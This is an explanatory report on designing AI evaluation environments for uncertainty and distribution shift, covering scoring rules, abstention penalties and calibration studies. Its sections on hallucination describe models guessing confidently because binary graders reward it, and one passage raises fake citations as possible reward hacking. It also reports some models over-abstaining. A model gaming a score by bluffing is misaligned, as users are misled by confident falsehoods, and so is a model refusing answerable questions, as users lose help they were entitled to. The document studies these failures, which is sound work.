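# Designing training and evaluation environments for uncertainty and distribution shift

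## Environments, uncertainty and distribution shift

Developers train and test AI systems in environments, which consist of tasks, the actions open to the system, the way the world responds to those actions, and the rule that scores the result. An environment may be as small as a list of questions with an answer key or as large as a simulated office. Most environments exist to teach or measure competence. Statistics, machine learning and AI safety research all bear on the narrower question of what a system does when it does not know the answer or when its situation no longer resembles its training. An environment can reward the system for recognizing these cases, or unintentionally teach it to proceed as usual.

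### A quiz and a terminal

A quiz with a grader is about the simplest environment there is. The system reads a question and picks one of four options, and a short program checks the choice against an answer key. The system's answers don't change the next question and can't break anything.

A language-model agent, which acts over many steps through tools such as a terminal or browser, works in a more responsive environment. Terminal-Bench, a standard test of such agents, has 89 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as containing a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer system to work in), a set of test scripts and a worked solution. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) write a terminal task as a triple $(I, E, G)$ of instruction, execution environment and grader. The agent reads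 $I$, then alternates between typing a command and reading the terminal's output until it stops. $G$ then checks the outcome, and the task succeeds if $G = 1$.

Splitting the task this way lets a designer change the world without changing the goal or the scoring. Suppose an agent has always saved its output to /workspace, and the designer makes that directory read-only. $I$ and $G$ are unchanged, but the old sequence of commands now fails. An agent that works out why can restore write access and finish the task.

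The word "environment" is used in different ways. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, count the grader as part of the task, while older reinforcement-learning usage puts the reward inside the environment. Barber and Denain also say that the same environments are used for both testing and training. In training, the model attempts a task several times, the grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of these algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if every attempt earns the same score.

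### Three ways the world can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the right answer. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define a shift as any difference in the joint distribution of the two:

$$P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X, Y).$$

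The joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$, so shifts can be sorted by which factor changes and which stays fixed, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does.

A change in the input distribution $P(X)$ that leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed is usually called covariate shift. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings, where the objects look different but keep the same labels.

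Label shift occurs when the frequencies of the answers, $P(Y)$, change but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. The standard example is a disease that was rare during training and has since become common. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays from pneumonia patients and on 10% of the rest. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a shadow means about a 7% chance of disease; if 20% have it, the same shadow means 67%. A system that still reports 7% is then badly wrong, even though the disease looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift because the mix of X-rays changes too. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter "Environment and Distribution Shift" distinguishes them by the direction of cause, and treats label shift as the right assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms.

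Under concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays fixed, so the same input can have a different right answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which a doctor would once have labeled as bacterial pneumonia but might label as COVID-19 after 2020. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a milder example, in which an article counts as local news at one newspaper and world news at another.

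The shifts differ in how a system could detect them. Paintings look unlike photographs, so a single input may be enough to suggest a shift. A change in the prevalence of a disease shows up only across many patients. Under pure concept shift, the inputs look the same as before, so the system can detect the change only if someone supplies correct answers.

A test may also have correct answers that never appeared in training. Liu and colleagues describe a classifier trained only on cats and dogs and then tested on a monkey. It can only answer "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong. The monkey is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that was absent or very rare in training.

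The notation fits agents less well. An agent's commands determine what it sees next, so a shift can be in how the environment responds to an action, as with the read-only directory, and remain hidden until the agent takes that action.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more information could remove, such as a system's uncertainty about the capital of Burkina Faso when it has never read about the country. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how a fair coin will land, would remain even with more information.

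The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty blurs once a system can ask questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of the query "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The answer depends on the country, which the user has not given. This uncertainty is irreducible for a system that must answer at once, but a system that can ask "In which country?" can remove it in a single exchange. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a count that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries.

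Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns the same worry into a proof. Imagine two situations, $X=0$ and $X=1$. All the training data $D$ come from $X=0$, where the label is a fair coin flip. At $X=1$ the label equals a hidden bit $J$, about which the training data carry no information. The system must predict a label $Y_\star$ at $X=1$. The standard decomposition of its uncertainty, averaged over possible datasets, is

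$$\underbrace{H(Y_\star \mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y_\star \mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y_\star \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, the part of that uncertainty that learning $J$ would remove. Anyone who knew $J$ would know the answer, so the aleatoric term is zero. The epistemic term is one bit, and it stays at one bit after a million more training examples, but a single observation at $X=1$ brings it to zero. Young concludes that an uncertainty is "reducible" only relative to a way of gathering information. In a noisy version of the example, if a small fraction $\eta$ of the training data comes from $X=1$, the system needs on the order of $1/\eta$ examples before its uncertainty falls much.

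*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a 2026 research agenda by UC Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut, describes a hypothetical robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that was always clear. Now there is a vase on the counter. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. The robot could resolve this by asking its owner one question, but not by training more at a clear counter.

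Researchers still disagree about what the two terms mean. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but near its minimum if the term means the number of hypotheses left. A later paper on predictive uncertainty, also titled *Position* (2026), finds that studies keep redefining the terms implicitly and inconsistently. A designer of environments can mostly avoid this disagreement by asking what the system could do in the environment to find out what it doesn't know.

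### Where the concern comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, described the problem in roughly its present form. A system is trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and then used on another, $p^*$, with few or no labels to reveal its mistakes. The paper's goals are for the system to often perform well on $p^*$ and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or request human input. Its examples include a cleaning robot, trained on factory floors, that uses the same harsh chemicals in an office and tries to wash the office pets with soap, and a speech recogniser, trained on clean recordings, that gets noisy ones wrong with high confidence.

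Much of the paper's discussion covers how to detect a shift, including the weak points of existing methods. Many methods assume covariate shift, meaning that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. Nobody can check that assumption without labels from the new distribution, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. The paper then considers what a system should do after detecting a shift. An agent could move closer to a speaker it cannot hear, or try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. Reinforcement learning made little use of such options, the paper suggests, perhaps because its popular environments were "typically not rich enough to require such subtle management of uncertainty."

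*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of small environments for AI safety problems, including one for distribution shift. Each environment had a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measured whether the agent behaved as intended. The two learning algorithms tested, A2C and Rainbow, did not solve the suite satisfactorily.

Agents have since become much more capable, but research on their uncertainty has lagged. Plaut writes that researchers have studied shift detection widely in image classification but less in agents, where the greatest safety risks lie. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most work on measuring language models' uncertainty "still centers on single-turn question-answering". The gap is narrowing. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) applied three families of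 single-turn methods to whole sequences of agent actions, using five models and four tool-use datasets, and found that the methods often carry over usefully, but unevenly. Of the eight families of methods that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares, three originated in work on agents and five in single-turn work.

Plaut attributes some failures to causes other than distribution shift. Some faults are present in training but nobody catches them, and some harms arise from interactions between agents that each behave safely alone.

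### What an environment needs before care pays

Care means acting in a way that fits what one does not know, such as by abstaining, asking, checking, or trying a reversible step first. Training that reinforces high-scoring attempts teaches care only if careful attempts score higher than careless ones, and a test detects care only if careful and careless systems get different scores. A model may also learn caution elsewhere, for instance from worked examples of declining to answer, and carry it into the environment. But an environment that does not reward caution will not reinforce it, and one that rewards guessing more will weaken it.

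Suppose the earlier quiz has 100 questions, and the system can correctly answer 80 of them. The other 20 come from a subject absent from its training, and a guess among the four options is right one time in four. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. A careful system answers the 80, abstains on the 20 and scores 80. A careless one also guesses at the 20, gets 5 right and 15 wrong on average, and scores $80 + 5 - 15 = 70$. The careful system's ten-point lead depends on five features of the quiz, and removing any one of them eliminates the lead.

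| Version of the quiz | Careful system | Careless system |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 80 | 70 |
| "I don't know" loses a point, like an error | 60 | 70 |
| Familiar questions replace the 20 unfamiliar ones | 100 | 100 |
| No way to answer "I don't know" | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers lose nothing | 80 | 85 |
| A telltale phrase marks every unfamiliar question | 80 | 80, if it abstains at the phrase |

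*Careful behavior must be able to earn a better score.* A penalty for errors does not encourage abstention if abstentions incur it too, which happens whenever a grader treats everything except the right answer as a failure. The terminal grader $G$ works this way. It rewards an agent that diagnoses the read-only directory and finishes the job, but an agent that stops and correctly reports that it cannot proceed safely gets the same failing score as one that wrecks the file system.

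*Some cases must call for care.* If the system knows every answer, a careful version and an overconfident one both score 100, and training has no difference to reinforce. Too many hard cases are just as bad, because a quiz made up entirely of unanswerable questions gives the highest score to a system that has learned only to write "I don't know". The mix must include enough answerable and unanswerable questions that a system scores poorly if it always refuses or always answers confidently.

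A careful system also needs an action that expresses its caution. Without an "I don't know" option, it has to guess just as a careless system does, and its doubt doesn't affect the score. The classifier with the monkey has the same problem. In a richer environment, the system might ask a supervisor a question or inspect a file before overwriting it. The environment then has to respond, because asking a question that never gets a reply is just a slower way of abstaining.

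*Errors have to be penalised.* If a wrong answer loses no points, guessing can only raise the score, which is why so many ordinary tests favour it. The penalty needed to discourage a guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. In interactive environments, the penalty also depends on what consequences the environment allows. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* remarks that there is a limit to how bad a mistake can be in an Atari game. The same is largely true of a container that resets after every attempt, where an agent loses no more by deleting the wrong directory than by failing in any other way.

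*Surface cues must not reveal which questions are unfamiliar.* Suppose every unfamiliar question happens to begin "According to recent reports". A system can then score 80 by abstaining whenever those words appear, without tracking what it knows. Training cannot separate this trick from abstaining out of real uncertainty, because both earn the same score. On a quiz without the phrase, the system that learned the trick guesses at all 20 unfamiliar questions and drops back to 70. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a related danger in environments for safe exploration, where agents can overfit to the possible catastrophes if these are too idiosyncratic. It proposes a broad set of environments with conceptually distinct pitfalls.

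## How scoring rules reward guessing or abstaining

In the quiz above, a system that guesses at 20 questions it knows nothing about gains five points on average if wrong answers lose nothing. Guessing still raises the expected score when a correct guess is much less likely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

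### Why guessing wins under plain accuracy

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*). A grader is binary if every answer earns 0 or 1 and every abstention earns 0. The system doesn't know the answer key, but it has some beliefs about what the key might contain. The list of plausible answers is finite, and at least one of them must earn the point, so their probabilities of being right sum to at least one. At least one answer therefore has a positive probability of being right. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining has an expected score of zero, so abstaining is never the best choice under a binary grader, no matter how little the system knows.

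*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), compares two models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, meaning it never confidently states a plausible falsehood. Model B is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. B outscores A on every benchmark with a binary grader.

Something close to this pair exists. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, such as the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the ideal model gets as many right as it can without attempting the ones it is not confident about. OpenAI compared two of its own models on the test:

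| Share of all SimpleQA questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, but its hallucination rate across all questions is almost three times as high. The gap is much smaller when only the questions each model attempted are counted. On those, o4-mini's rate is about 76% and the newer model's is about 54%, so the newer model is still wrong more often than right when it answers.

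### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at how four prominent leaderboards scored uncertainty in June 2025. The leaderboards used ten benchmarks in total, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (2,294 real software problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions). Only WildBench gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. It uses a language model to grade chat responses on a ten-point scale, and a guess may still score higher than "I don't know". Under its rubric, "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4, the score for a response that does not help the user solve the problem, while a fair response containing factual errors gets a 5 or 6. SWE-bench has the same weakness as the terminal grader described earlier, since a wrong patch and an honest report of being stuck both fail.

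The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for prominence. HELM, the large collection behind one of the leaderboards, contains tests on which "I don't know" is the right answer. One is BBQ, a test of social bias with questions such as which of two people running from a bombing planted the bomb. But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers attend to the few headline scores. Developers use those scores to choose training data, algorithms and which model to release, so a technique that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy seems to make the model worse.

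Their evidence for that last step is weaker than the mathematics. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an experimental study of invented references, points out that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. A model might invent a birthday because guessing scored well, or because it cannot detect that it lacks the information.

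Missing knowledge produces errors before any benchmark is used. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained to predict text will generate some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. Facts with no pattern to them, such as most people's birthdays, are impossible to classify unless the training text contained them. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen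 once estimates how much the text left out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound applies to models that are calibrated in a weak sense, as pretraining tends to make them. Later training can bring the error rate below the bound by teaching the model to abstain, and Vempala, in a talk with the same title as the paper, sees no reason in principle why this could not reduce the rate to zero.

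### Setting a price on errors

The usual remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A system that has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-L) = p - L(1-p)$$

from answering and 0 from abstaining. Answering is better when $p - L(1-p) > 0$, which rearranges to

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

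This $t$ is the correctness threshold. With no penalty it is 0, so any guess is worth making. With a penalty of $L = 1$ it is one half, and with $L = 3$ it is three quarters. A designer can get any desired threshold $t$ below 1 by setting $L = t/(1-t)$.

Suppose a system has confidence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in its answers to three questions, and that these confidences are accurate. The table gives the expected points from answering each one.

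| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Answer all three | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 (answer all) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 (answer the first two) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 0.6 (answer only the first) |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 | 0 (abstain on all) |

At $L = 9$ the first question sits exactly on the threshold, so answering it and skipping it are equally good.

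A designer can get the same incentives without negative scores by paying for abstention. Give 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Then answering has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining a certain score of $t$, so the system should answer when $p > t$, as before. The two schemes are one score on two scales. Subtracting $t$ from each outcome and dividing by $1-t$ turns $(1, t, 0)$ into

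$$\left(1,\; 0,\; -\frac{t}{1-t}\right) = (1, 0, -L).$$

In the example with $L = 3$, answering only the first question earns $0.9 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.4$ on the second scale, abstaining on everything earns 2.25, and answering all three earns 1.8. The policies rank in the same order on the penalty scale, where they earn 0.6, 0 and −1.8.

That equivalence holds for one threshold at a time. When a benchmark averages over several thresholds, the choice of scale matters, because the penalty scale multiplies score differences by $1/(1-t)$, which is 2 at $t = 0.5$ and 10 at $t = 0.9$. An average of penalty scores therefore depends mostly on the highest threshold.

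It also helps to know what makes a total positive. If a system answers a share $c$ of the questions and is right on a share $a$ of those, its average score is

$$c\,\big(a - L(1-a)\big) = \frac{c\,(a-t)}{1-t}.$$

So it beats a system that always says "I don't know" exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above $t$. At $L = 3$, a system that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer, expecting to gain 0.6 points per question, and will instead lose 0.6 on average. Overconfidence and recklessness both lower the score, so we can't distinguish them from the score alone.

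These ideas are not new. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input, and OpenAI notes that some standardised tests have long deducted marks for errors. On a test with four options, a penalty of $L = 1/3$ is enough to remove any expected gain from a blind guess, because the threshold $t$ is then one quarter, which is also the chance of guessing correctly. Guessing still raises the expected score if the test-taker can rule out even one wrong option.

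Some scores that look like a penalty work differently. The code collection Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* reports, along with the plain percentages, an F-score: the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With $N$ questions, $A$ attempts and $C$ right answers, this works out to

$$F = \frac{2C}{N+A}.$$

Attempting one more question, with probability $p$ of being right, raises the expected F-score when $p > C/(N+A)$, which equals $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 0.6 therefore gains from any guess more than 30% likely to be right, and a model with an F-score of 0.2 gains from any guess more than 10% likely to be right. The threshold is never higher than one half and is lowest for models with the lowest F-scores.

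### Telling the system how errors count

Designers have traditionally applied penalties when marking answers, without stating them in the prompt. A model that often abstains then scores poorly on a benchmark that counts only right answers, even if it would have guessed when instructed to. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question includes the scoring for right answers, errors and abstentions. For $t = 0.75$, for example, a line after the question instructs the model to abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right, and states that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. For $t = 0$, the line instructs it never to abstain. They want developers to add such lines to the main existing benchmarks, because special hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

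In a rerun of SimpleQA, o4-mini got more questions right than GPT-5-mini because it guessed more often. Given only the question, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. When the models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% correct while o4-mini stayed about the same at 20.2%, which reversed their ranking.

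The same figures give a rough check on whether GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on the right questions. The instruction made it answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, but it got only about 6 more right. Under 10% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give, so its abstentions were mostly well placed. They were also easy to switch off, since that one line in the prompt raised its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions.

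In the main experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a consistency check, a simple technique for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The researchers ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through four models in February 2026, with and without the check. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

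| Model | Rule hidden, $L=0$ | Rule hidden, $L=1$ | Rule stated, $L=0$ | Rule stated, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers all four models' scores in the first column, which shows ordinary accuracy. It raises every score in the two columns with a stated rule, and also at the stricter stated penalties of 3 and 9.

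The difference between the first two columns is the error rate, which we can use to work out when the check improves the score. With Gemini 3 Pro, the check lost about 10 right answers per hundred questions and removed about 19 wrong ones, so it raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. With GPT-5, it lost 7 and removed about 30, so the penalty only has to be more than about a quarter of a point. Almost any penalty would favour the check, but plain accuracy counts only the right answers lost.

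But the second column shows that all four models also score higher with the check when the penalty of 1 is hidden, so the penalty itself makes the check worth adopting. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust to it. Without the check, telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed.

In the third column, the rule is never to abstain, so a check that ends in "I don't know" makes no sense. The researchers replaced it with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains in that column therefore come from choosing between answers rather than from abstaining, and they do not show that a model can abstain without lowering its score under plain accuracy.

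At $L = 3$ and $L = 9$, all four models scored below zero without the check. Abstaining on all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. In every case but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. By the formula above, their accuracy on the questions they answered was under 75% at $L = 3$ and under 90% at $L = 9$.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's narrow scope by calling it stylised. They used default settings and did not adjust for the extra computation, although the check needs two answers and a judgement for every question. The questions are all short and factual, and newer models have since replaced the four they tested. The experiment measured which scores would favour a technique, but did not test whether models become more honest when developers select them by such scores.

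### Whether models act on the stated rule

An open rubric is useful only if models respond to it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stated penalties for wrong answers, from 0.1 to 100, in the prompt and measured how often models abstained. At a penalty of 100, a system should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were usually wrong, the abstention rate barely changed as the penalty grew. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made no noticeable difference.

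Wang and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence and applied the threshold themselves, overriding the models' own decisions. For penalties of 10 and above, this improved the scores of all ten models in their table. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They take this as a sign that models have useful information about their own uncertainty and fail to act on it. That seems right but incomplete. The models' confidence was also too high, because all ten scores were still negative after the correction, and a system that never answered would have beaten every one of them.

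In other experiments, models responded only partly to the threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models a threshold and compared their decisions with confidence measured beforehand. Google's Gemma 3 27B correctly abstained more when the threshold was high and when its confidence was low. But it gave its confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about two thirds of a point in the threshold. Models can also be too cautious. In the same line of experiments, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

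*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the most detailed test, which used the wording of Kalai and colleagues on small open models. The main set was 12 checkpoints (versions saved at three stages of training) from four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold stated as 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only the answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

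The second figure is weaker evidence for the open rubric than it looks, because with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention slightly, by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The models were also inconsistent on individual questions. A system that abstains at a threshold of 0.5 should also abstain on the same question at 0.9, unless its confidence has changed. On average, 13.5% of a checkpoint's questions showed a reversal of this kind, and for one checkpoint 40% did.

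One possible explanation is that the models had no usable estimate of their chances of being correct. To test this, Moon showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The main 12 checkpoints still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded in this simplified task. But when they had to decide without being told the probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

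These findings don't flatly contradict the *Nature* experiment, in which abstention did rise with the threshold. Moon tested four of the small models on questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and found that they, too, scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Unlike the frontier models, none of them abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. More capable models, or models trained in particular ways, may be better at following a stated rule. Wang and colleagues' flat results for models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini suggest that in early 2026 models were still far from reliable at this, at least when the prompt states a penalty and the questions are very hard.

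Designers of such a test should vary the threshold on the same questions and check whether the decisions change with it, because a high abstention rate at a single threshold could come entirely from the wording.

Moon also tested a program that decided whether to give the model's answer. It prompted the model for the probability that its answer was true, corrected that figure using questions with known answers, and gave the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. When the correction was fitted on the same mix of questions as the test, the program appropriately answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. To test distribution shift, Moon fitted the correction on one trivia set, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, whose questions were sampled evenly from well-known to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the program now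 answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had abstained on all of them. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program abstained too often but still did well at 0.5. A correction that works on familiar questions can therefore produce overconfidence on unfamiliar ones, which a designer will miss by testing only on familiar questions.

### Unstated stakes and hedged answers

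People rarely mention a penalty when they ask a chatbot a question, so tests with hidden scoring rules are closer to ordinary use, an advantage Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to follow scoring instructions when they appear and guess as freely as ever when they don't, and it would still get full marks on a test that states its scoring rules.

The right penalty also depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues give the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, from a right answer to no answer to a wrong one. Any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking, so the ranking is compatible with every confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A test with hidden, context-specific penalties could measure whether a model judges the stakes well,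 but somebody would first have to put numbers on very different harms, which Kalai and colleagues admit is hard. Open rubrics avoid this problem by testing a simpler skill, since they specify the penalty and the model doesn't have to judge the stakes itself.

Real answers also don't fall neatly into right, wrong and absent. When asked for a birthday, a model might answer "sometime in autumn", or give a date and add that it is a guess. Either could be more useful than no answer, depending on the person asking. A three-way grade ignores the hedge and counts the response as right, wrong or absent. It also treats an answer held with 76% confidence the same as one held with 99%, provided both are over the threshold, so the model isn't rewarded for telling the user which is which. Scoring stated probabilities deals with that problem, but it requires the model to give a number that users may ignore.

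Even plain abstentions are hard to count. In Moon's tests, with the original wording of the rule, 12.7% of replies opened by declining to answer. The grading model counted another 7.7% as abstentions based on their content, though they didn't open that way. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were of the second kind. For one additional model, the abstention rate was 20% when counted by content and 1% when counted by an explicit phrase. Since an abstention and an error can differ by several points, the choice of grader can determine whether a model scores above zero.

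### Who scores this way

Adoption so far is patchy. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, uses the same penalty. A fixed penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold for answering at one half on every question. That improves on a threshold of zero but would be far too lenient for the lift.

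The research group Epoch AI instead encourages models to guess. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that it runs Google's revised set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and reports the share answered correctly, whereas Google uses the F-score. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so their accuracy depended on their willingness to guess as well as their knowledge. In August 2026, after trying nine wordings on 12 models, Epoch AI began adding a line to the prompt that calls the task a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The models it retested had declined an average of 15% of questions without the line and declined under 1% with it.

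This is almost exactly Kalai and colleagues' open rubric for $L = 0$, although it looks like the opposite of what they want. The rule is visible, every model guesses, and the scores compare the models' knowledge fairly. But the scores no longer show which models abstain when they should. Measuring that would require a second run of the same 1,000 questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers, and preferably a third with a different penalty.

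## Testing stated probabilities and forecasts

Evaluators can have a system state a probability instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. The system states how likely its answer is to be right, or how likely an event is to happen, and evaluators score that number once they know the correct answer or the outcome.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability $r$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the answer was right (or the event happened) and 0 otherwise, averaged over $N$ questions:

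$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). If one model gives an event a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.95, both predict that it will happen, but their Brier scores differ. The scores are 0.20 and 0.0025 if the event happens, and 0.30 and 0.90 if it doesn't.

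A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a system believes that its answer has a chance $q$ of being right and reports $r$. Its expected loss is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when $r = q$. With $q = 0.7$, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1.0. Some natural-looking scores don't favor the honest report. If the loss were the absolute gap $|r - o|$, the expected loss would be 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a report of 1.0, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

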